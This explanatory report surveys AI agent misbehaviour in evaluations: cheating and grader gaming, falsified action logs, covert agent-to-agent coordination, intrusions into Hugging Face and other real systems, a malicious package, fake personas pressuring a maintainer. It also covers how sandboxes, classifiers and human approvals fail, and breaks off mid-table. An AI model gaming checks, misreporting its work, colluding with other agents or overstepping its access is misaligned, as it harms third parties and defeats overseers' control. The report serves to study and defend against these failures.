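METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases so far in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own capability tests and 24 from public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and tried to hide something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring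 could have caught every case.

The catalogue shows how agents misbehave but not how often. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only the ones it thought most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, perhaps only because Anthropic describes its incidents in more detail than other companies do.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and every model it examined attempted to cheat in some runs, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. When asked afterwards, the models did not always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI used another model to search the transcripts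 and treats the results as lower bounds, since that model may have missed some attempts.

The newest comparison between models comes from the security company Gray Swan, which launched Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Its cheating test covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Some of the results are:

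| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Because every model faced the same scenarios, differences this large are probably real. The three Gemini models differ greatly from one another, so knowing which company made a model doesn't reliably predict how it will behave. Low scores also call for some caution, because a cheating rate only includes cheating that somebody noticed. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it was somewhat reassured that the model cheated openly, because open misbehaviour is easy to detect. It warned that a later model with far fewer visible problems might have learned to hide them. Nothing in Gray Swan's results indicates that GPT-6.2 Astra did this.

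### Why the rates cannot be compared

METR's 16% and Gray Swan's 0.8% measure different things as shares of different totals, so they don't show that cheating has fallen by a factor of 20.

| Measurement | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| METR's longest tasks | Runs in which the agent cheated | Runs that appeared to succeed |
| METR's catalogue | Selected cases of overreach or deception | No fixed total |
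| SpecBench | Difference between two pass rates | Tests, not runs |
| AISI | Detected attempts to cheat | Runs of cybersecurity tasks |
| Gray Swan | Runs in which the agent cheated | All runs, averaged over 25 scenarios |

The same agent behaviour can give different cheating rates, depending on how the rate is calculated. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and appears to succeed in 25. It cheated in four of those 25, and in ten other runs it tried to cheat and failed. Successful cheating is 16% of apparent successes but 4% of all runs, and counting failed attempts as well raises the share of all runs to 14%.

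The definitions differ too. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which a user asks an agent to free up space in a shared file store, and the agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using. This counts as cheating because the agent reached its goal by crossing a boundary, but METR might class it as overreach, and SpecBench would not measure it. METR believes that the wording of a task and the prompts in the scaffold can also change how often a model cheats, so even the same model could have different cheating rates in two laboratories.

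User reports can't settle the question either. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified public complaints about agents. An automatic classifier labelled 622 as destructive actions, 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. These counts may understate how often agents game tests relative to how often they destroy things, because users are more likely to notice missing files than a gamed test that looks like a success.

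### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 several hundred OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how a test would grade them. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag, which shows that the attack worked. OpenAI was running the test to learn what its models could do, and the models had fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

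*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In May, agents in training had begun leaving one another messages through a shared internal service, and some had found ways onto the internet. One OpenAI team saw some of this late that month. But when heavy use by agents caused an outage on July 4, the leaders who responded did not understand what the messages meant. OpenAI blocked the weakness it knew about and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. It then resumed its cybersecurity tests, with tens of thousands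 of agents running in parallel.

On the evening of July 8, one agent concluded that it could not solve its task in the intended way. It left a request for help where agents in other sandboxes could read it, and they began to reply. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this unsanctioned message board. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. Submitting it would have given them full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second condition, that the agent must have used the intended flaw to get the flag. OpenAI's grader did not check this, but the agents expected it to do so by reading their transcripts, and they spent days trying to fool it.

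One agent, which had a large budget and the same task as the board's founder, gave other agents hundreds of assignments. Groups of agents tried to substitute easier target programs, tamper with the grader and falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries. These were small, obvious tests of the technique, but the researchers could not rule out subtler cases. Some agents ran experiments that risked ending their own runs so that other agents could learn more about the grader.

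The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Agents broke into the company's servers the next day, and about 700 eventually took part. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and obtained some private data. Most of the agents on the board stopped running early on July 12, probably because of something outside their control, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

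Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster there. OpenAI discovered what had happened after a security alert on July 19 and connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. The company says the events did not affect customer data. The events also did not improve the agents' scores. Many agents had the correct flag, which was all their grader required, for days before they attacked Hugging Face.

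A few agents declined to participate. One described the board in its reasoning as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and added, "We should not". Another asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A third vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the second dropped it. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

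### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on the main events but emphasise different things. OpenAI presents the refusals as a sign that some ethical boundaries could remain active. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns very rarely limited what agents did. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined it. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did. Both accounts are accurate, but the investigators' account better shows how much protection those boundaries offered.

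The accounts also differ on the motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was agents trying to look up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues used a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to learn about the grader and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's report also describes agents that kept attacking because of what they expected the grader to check, so the accounts disagree less than they first appear to.

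The number of impossible tasks is less certain. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that agents cannot use the intended flaw to solve about 30% to 40% of the tasks. The figures probably differ partly because OpenAI's grader accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so models may have "solved" some impossible tasks another way. Some of the 198 may also be possible but very hard.

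Neither account is fully independent of OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and spent six days at the company. OpenAI supplied their data and could remove confidential information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They had far more material than three people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They caught it making mistakes and warn that it may have described the agents too charitably. Their estimates of how many agents took part are more dependable than their explanation of why the agents did so.

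### What makes agents cheat

Impossible tasks are the best-supported explanation for why the agents started looking for a way to cheat. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Per task, one from that set was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

AISI had a similar but smaller incident after accidentally misconfiguring a cybersecurity task so that no one could solve it. The model it was testing ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed and triggered a security alert. ImpossibleBench tests whether models cheat when given coding tasks that are deliberately unsolvable.

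Agents also cheat on tasks they could do honestly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. The agent that wrote the table of stored outputs had already written a partly working compiler. An agent with an impossible task can stop and report the problem, but OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up.

That persistence probably explains how an ordinary attempt to cheat became a campaign lasting several days. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were responsible for most of the incident, and that some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. Many had budgets large enough to run for days. Persistence alone doesn't make an agent cheat, though. Xu and Wu's office agents never used a prohibited tool, even at maximum effort, and they had a legitimate way to set aside items they couldn't complete.

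Training may explain why these agents tried breaking the rules. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. As the run went on, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. The training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI also found that agents that were supposed to be separate messaged each other more often as training progressed. It suspects that this habit spread from exercises that taught agents to cooperate.

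This is plausible, but OpenAI has not published a comparison with a similar model trained without those rewards, and the independent investigation did not cover the question. This part of the explanation therefore depends on OpenAI's own analysis. Other evidence supports it. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. AISI attributes the differences it saw between models largely to how developers had trained them, since general capability did not predict cheating.

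The model's surroundings had a large effect on its behavior, as well as the habits it had learned. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and standing instructions, which the July tests had lacked. A model that is fairly safe in a product can therefore be dangerous in a laboratory. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its research systems.

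Influence from other agents best explains how many joined in. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's files. The share then rose quickly to over 90%. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, citing "task impossible, peers doing it". Another had paused over unauthorised code until a third agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The second agent treated this as permission, although the third had no authority to give it.

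The incident alone doesn't show how much imitation mattered, because the board also gave agents tools, credentials and advice. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested imitation more directly in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Vaid controlled the contents of a shared record of teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

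Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent cheating. When Vaid changed only the cheat's label from accepted to rejected, most agents still copied it. In a separate test, 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down. When agents were also given a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

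Vaid's experiments show that cheating can spread among agents just because they see one another's work, without an organiser, stolen credentials or an impossible task. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These percentages can't be applied to the July incident, because passing tests dishonestly is a much smaller step than breaking into another company's servers. Imitation also can't explain the first agent, which began looking for help before there was anyone to copy.

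## Sandboxes, permissions and backups

An agent that attempts an out-of-scope action does harm only if its environment allows the action. In 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke audited, an agent's action took effect outside its authorised scope. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the sandbox. In 19 of the 22, Bouke found open internet access from a supposedly isolated environment, often combined with another weakness, such as an exposed credential or a test target that shared its name with a real company.

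These figures can't show how often boundaries hold, because blocked attempts are rarely reported as incidents. An audit of published incidents would look much the same even if agents had failed a thousand times for every success. The reports also leave out how many attempts came before the successful one, so nobody can calculate a boundary yield from them.

A few evaluations count both attempts and successes. In one that Bouke cites, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs, and the environment stopped it in 20 of those 23. In another, agents tried in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so the environment stopped about half of those that tried. Only 23 of the 102 evaluations in the audit distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones, and 12 of those do so only partly.

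The incidents are also a poor sample of ordinary work, since 21 of the 22 happened in evaluations, internal tests or training. The only one from a deployed product was a database deletion in July 2025, which was caused by excessive permissions, not network access. The count of 19 is slightly too high because it includes an incident at AISI, whose testers had deliberately allowed internet access. A second coder checked three other parts of the audit but not this one. Open network access would still be by far the most common weakness in the record even if a few of these cases were wrongly counted.

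### What each layer stops, costs and misses

File and process isolation limits what an agent can open and change on the computer where it runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, describes the version in Claude Code. The operating system lets the agent, and every program it starts, change files only in the agent's working folder. An agent that makes a mistake can then damage the project but not the rest of the developer's machine. The GPT-5.6 agents that deleted users' home directories were running without this protection.

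A virtual machine gives stronger isolation. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, explains that Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has shared. The user can make a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. In the first version, any failure while the machine was starting made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine and left only the code execution inside. Customers' security teams also found that their software could not monitor activity inside it. They can collect logs afterwards, but these do not replace live monitoring.

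Isolation doesn't protect the files inside the boundary. An agent can ruin the folder it is working in, and even if the settings forbid deletion, it can still replace a good file with a bad one. The boundary also has to be in place before the agent reads anything. By January 2026, outside researchers had reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code in a downloaded project run before the user agreed to trust the project.

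Network limits control where an agent can send data and which outside systems it can change. The sandbox usually has no network access except through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes traffic only to approved addresses. Anthropic argues that file and network limits depend on each other, because an agent with unrestricted network access can send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access can probably gain access to the network.

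In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's training and the filters around it had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented the theft.

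Agents often need the internet to install software or read documentation, so somebody has to set up each exception to a network block. Data can also leave through these exceptions. An outside researcher found that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account, through an address that Cowork needs to function. Anthropic's proxy now passes only requests that carry the session's token. The company also treats approving an address as permission for everything an agent could do there, which describes the risk much better than calling the address a "safe destination".

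Credentials determine what an agent can do once it reaches another system. Under least privilege, each credential covers a single task and expires soon afterwards. In the online version of Claude Code, the real credentials for a code repository never enter the sandbox. The agent holds a substitute that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is sending changes to the agreed branch (a separate line of work in the repository) before adding the real credential. Cowork's virtual machine receives a limited token for each session, and the operator can revoke it without locking out the user. The PocketOS agent, in contrast, found a token with power over the company's whole account.

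Narrow permissions require someone to work out in advance what each task needs, and a missing permission stops the work. This makes people more likely to grant a broad role instead, and agents do this too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Narrow permissions also can't prevent mistakes within their scope. If a token allows an agent to edit a customer table, the agent can blank every row. Siddik's *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) adds that privilege limits give less assurance when an agent can find or install new tools during a run, because the operator set the limits for a known set of tools.

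Separating test systems from live ones helps prevent a common mistake, in which the agent acts on the wrong copy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an incident in which an agent attempted to change the structure of a live database. Giving each system its own accounts and credentials is more reliable than using different names or a warning in the instructions, which help only if the agent interprets them correctly. The operator has to pay for a second copy of the system, fill it with realistic data and keep it similar to the first. Some work, such as releases and urgent repairs, still has to happen on the live system.

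For that work, the operator can require a person's confirmation before any irreversible action. The request is most useful if it comes from the service that holds the data and states which system the action affects, how much data will be deleted and whether any copy will remain. The agent then can't describe the action misleadingly. But confirmation slows the work, and it fails when the person shares the agent's misunderstanding, as Alexey Grigorev did.

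The remaining protections make data recoverable when a deletion does go through. With delayed deletion, the service hides the data at once but keeps it for a fixed period. A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment, and a backup is a copy stored elsewhere. None of these helps if the agent's own credential lets it end the delay or delete the copies.

How much an operator can recover depends on how often the service makes copies, how long it keeps them and how soon people notice the damage. If the service makes a copy every i hours, restoring the latest one loses at most i hours of changes, and i/2 on average. If it keeps each copy for r days and people take d days to notice the damage, recovery requires d < r. Customers notice an empty database within minutes, but an agent that corrupts one record in a hundred might escape notice until the last good copy has expired. Keeping copies for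 longer costs more and retains personal data that someone may have asked the operator to erase. Backups can't undo a data leak, and customers may have no service during the restoration.

### A database deletion, layer by layer

Suppose an agent makes much the same mistake as the one at PocketOS. While trying to reconnect a test server to its database, it finds a powerful credential in an unrelated file and uses it to ask the cloud provider to delete the test database's storage. But the agent mistakenly names the live database in the request, and that database's backups are stored beside it.

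| Layer | What happens to the deletion | When the layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| File isolation | The agent can't open the unrelated file, so it never gets the credential | The credential is in the project folder |
| Network limits | The request never reaches the provider | The task needs the provider's interface, so its address is on the approved list |
| Short-lived, task-scoped credential | The provider rejects the request | The scope includes storage |
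| Separate test and live accounts | The agent can delete only test data | Both databases belong to one account |
| Confirmation | A person sees the live database's name and refuses | The person approves without reading |
| Delayed deletion | The operator cancels the deletion and loses nothing | Nobody notices in time, or the same credential can skip the delay |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | The operator restores the latest copy and loses the changes since then | The copy is too old, or it doesn't work and nobody has tested it |

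Any of the first five could prevent the loss of the live database, while delayed deletion and backups make it recoverable. If the layers failed independently, the chance of a deletion passing all the preventive ones would be the product of their failure rates:

P = m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × m₄ × m₅

If five layers each miss one attempt in five and fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past all of them is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Real layers often fail together, though. An administrator's token left in the project folder defeats file isolation, credential scoping and account separation at once. Only network limits and confirmation remain, and the chance rises 125-fold to 0.2², or 4%. The same token might also allow the agent to delete the backups. Asking what a single mistake would disable is therefore more informative than counting the layers.

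### Approval fatigue

For a long time, the main safeguard in coding agents was asking the user for confirmation. Claude Code originally asked before nearly every command or file change. In October 2025 Anthropic warned that constant requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Its remedy was a sandbox, inside which the agent could work without asking. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut permission requests by 84%.

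Users approve almost everything. Anthropic gave the approval rate as 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic gave it as 97% in August. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a diligent reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. An experiment that Anthropic published in August provides better evidence. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did not run the command.)

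The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model called a classifier reviews each action instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

The reviewers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding them to the classifier would have reduced the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%. They had no project to lose, so the study probably understates how careful people are with their own data. But even at the start of a session, they missed more than four in five of the commands they should have caught, so asking people for approval less often won't by itself make them vigilant.

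The type of request also seems to matter. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, and users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference still suggests saving people's attention for a few large decisions. Many users have already chosen to skip some of the small ones. In the same report, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

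Automatic review has its own errors. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in its project without review, and sends riskier actions to the classifier. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. In March, Anthropic reported these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Simulated data theft missed (of 1,000) |
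|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the slower stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. In 1,000 reviews, an agent would face about four false alarms with both stages and 85 with the filter alone. The 17% figure is the most relevant to data loss because it comes from 52 cases in which agents had overstepped in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

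In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to have its history erased. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect its decision. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, so it can't determine whether the agent looked up or guessed the name of a job it is about to cancel.

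Results depend heavily on how obvious the danger is. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of 128 ambiguous server-management scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which the classifier doesn't review. This is a second-hand account of deliberately difficult cases, but it is useful to compare with the 89% figure, which came from commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

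Some evidence from real use also favors auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose the two modes for different work, and a model graded the harm, so the gap doesn't prove that auto mode caused the lower rate. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible if reviewers treat each request as a rare and serious decision, which the testers in the experiment evidently did not.

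### When the boundary is not where people think it is

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs for any in which a model had reached the internet when it should not have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found six such runs, which made up three incidents. In each, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment.

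The models broke into the real systems of three organisations:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model took credentials from it and used them to get further into the company's systems.
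- An internal research model compromised a company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed until Anthropic's review in July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic lists checks that could have helped, including testing every route to the internet before the runs began, monitoring the logs live and reading more of the records afterwards. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

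The false statement about internet access gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise, but it doesn't fully excuse them. Opus recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system and carried on. Mythos wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it blamed both, citing the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and the details of the runs support this later view.

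According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its testers gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the third day after the activity began and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on someone being vigilant.

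No agent escaped from AISI's sandbox, which protected the institute's other systems, but nothing limited what agents could do to the outside world. AISI had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible within the agent's limits, though agents exceeded their limits in other runs where they had everything they needed.

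Third-party testing is a weak point for more than one company. An August news report, reproduced in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), says a model Meta was developing also broke into an outside system because of a testing company's misconfiguration.

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and is adding checks that a task's intended solution works. Anthropic now asks outside testers of pre-release models with reduced safeguards to block the internet by default, confirm before every evaluation that the block works, and make sure that each task has a solution. It also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the configuration is wrong, the second wording misleads the agent, but the instruction still applies.

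### What OpenAI's isolation measures cost

OpenAI, by contrast, had tested the sandbox that failed in July and believed it was secure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal service for installing software, which the sandbox had to let them use. As in Cowork, the isolation itself held, and the failure was in an opening that the agent needed for its work.

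OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company now requires stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code, and for software that a model's output could compromise. It has separated riskier work from the internet so that one compromised service should not be enough to get out. It has also removed vulnerable services shared between tasks, reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges, and begun using its own models to attack these boundaries continuously.

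To make these changes, OpenAI first stopped all runs in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account of the incident on August 26. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

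OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" but gives no total. It gives a figure only for the monitoring that accompanies the new isolation, which adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. The delay was also partly due to early tests suggesting that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework, so it is impossible to say how much of the lost time was due to better sandboxes. Anthropic made a similar sacrifice, suspending riskier training environments for several weeks. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

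### What a containment claim should state

Anthropic and Irregular believed that their environment was sealed, and OpenAI had tested its own, so an outsider learns very little from the word "sandboxed". After reviewing the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents and the research on containment, Siddik proposes that developers make claims specific enough to test. A claim should state the configuration, the agent's tools and privileges, every route to the network, the threat model (what the agent or an attacker might try) and a measured or justified bound on the chance of escape. The proposal comes from a single reviewer who relied on the companies' own accounts. No one has yet shown that such claims prevent incidents, though they would at least reveal which layer nobody has checked.

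Testing can supply the bound. Anthropic's rules for outside testers include having the model try to break out before an evaluation begins, under close supervision and without internet access, preferably inside a second sandbox. If the model makes n independent attempts and all of them fail, the highest escape rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model fails to escape its sandbox in 300 attempts, that supports an upper bound of about 1% on the chance of escape per attempt. A bound of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 failed attempts. A developer could then claim, for instance, a bound of 0.1% for a named model that failed to escape in 3,000 attempts with a code editor, a repository token that expires after eight hours and no network route except to the model itself.

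Deliberate attempts to escape a sandbox are much better evidence of whether it is secure than uneventful runs. Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to an intrusion, so a tester could watch thousands of runs without learning that the agent had internet access. Testing the connection directly would have revealed this immediately. Test results also apply only to the model and configuration tested. A more capable model may find a flaw that its predecessor missed in every attempt, and once one agent has found it, others may be able to exploit it every time.

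## Protecting the grader and letting the agent stop

A sandbox can keep an agent away from other people's systems but still leave the tests that score its work in the same folder as the agent. Protecting those tests requires another boundary between the agent and its grader. An agent with an impossible task also needs a way to stop safely.

### Separating the worker from the grader

The delivery function described earlier has visible tests at 1, 4 and 10 kilograms. If the agent writes the function, runs the tests and reports that they passed, the developer has only the agent's report to rely on. It is safer for the agent to hand over one file and for a separate process, which the agent can't reach, to run it. That process uses its own copy of the tests, adds tests at weights the agent has never seen, and records a score that doesn't depend on the agent's report.

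*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system with this kind of boundary. Its scaffold, SLA, works on problems such as speeding up a program or rewriting one in another language, using up to a billion tokens. An Advisor agent chooses experiments, and several Worker agents carry them out. No agent keeps its conversation between calls. The scaffold stores the programs and their scores, and builds a new context for each call. A trial has five steps.

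1. The scaffold gives a Worker its assignment, its best program so far and brief feedback on its last trial.
2. The Worker edits the files that the task allows. It can read the other task files but not change them. The operating system keeps it out of other Workers' folders, and it never receives the grader's code.
3. The scaffold runs and scores the program outside the Worker's environment, with limits on time and resources.
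4. The scaffold saves the program, the grader's output and a log of events, then clears the Worker's session and temporary files.
5. The Advisor plans the next experiments from the scaffold's summary of measured results.

This kind of design puts a different obstacle in each of the four routes to an unearned score.

| Route | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the visible tests | Hidden cases | The hidden cases may be too similar to the visible ones |
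| Finding existing answers | Limits on the network and on access to earlier results | The model may remember an answer from training |
| Altering the grader or its records | Scoring in a separate process, read-only tests and a protected log | The grader still has to run code that the agent wrote |
| Misreporting results | A score computed from the submitted work | A busy person may read only the agent's summary |

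The log should be append-only, meaning it accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified records of their own actions because they expected the grader to read them.

SLA achieved the best final result on every task in the study. Because SLA and its three rivals all used the same protected graders, the results don't show how much protecting a grader hurts performance or how much cheating it prevents. Zhang and colleagues were studying how to keep long searches productive, and they didn't test any system with an exposed grader.

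### A protected grader can still be wrong

Suppose the shop adds a surcharge for deliveries to islands, but the developer forgot about it when writing the tests. A function without the surcharge would pass both the visible and hidden tests, however well the developer had protected them. OpenAI's grader for ExploitGym had this kind of gap because it accepted a correct flag without checking how the agent got it. Isolation can't close such a gap, so somebody has to improve the tests or examine a sample of the high-scoring work.

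A test can also contradict the operator's instructions, so that the agent cannot both follow them and pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such conflicts deliberately by altering the tests of ordinary coding tasks so that no correct program could pass. Any pass therefore violated the instructions, so the pass rate measured how often the agent cheated.

They altered each task in two ways. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer, as if the shop's tests expected £6 for a 4-kilogram parcel that should cost £5. The "conflicting" version includes both the wrong test and the right one, so the function would have to return both £5 and £6 for the same parcel. The tasks were 349 repairs to real software projects, from a benchmark called SWE-bench, and 103 shorter programming puzzles, from LiveCodeBench. A language model wrote the altered tests. For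 the software repairs, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the known correct repair or with no repair.

Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 nevertheless cheated on 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more. Agents also cheated more often on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, perhaps because getting a wrong test to pass still requires some understanding of the code. The cheating rate therefore reflects a model's skill as well as its willingness to cheat.

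The researchers then changed the agents' working conditions. The figures below all come from the conflicting versions.

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
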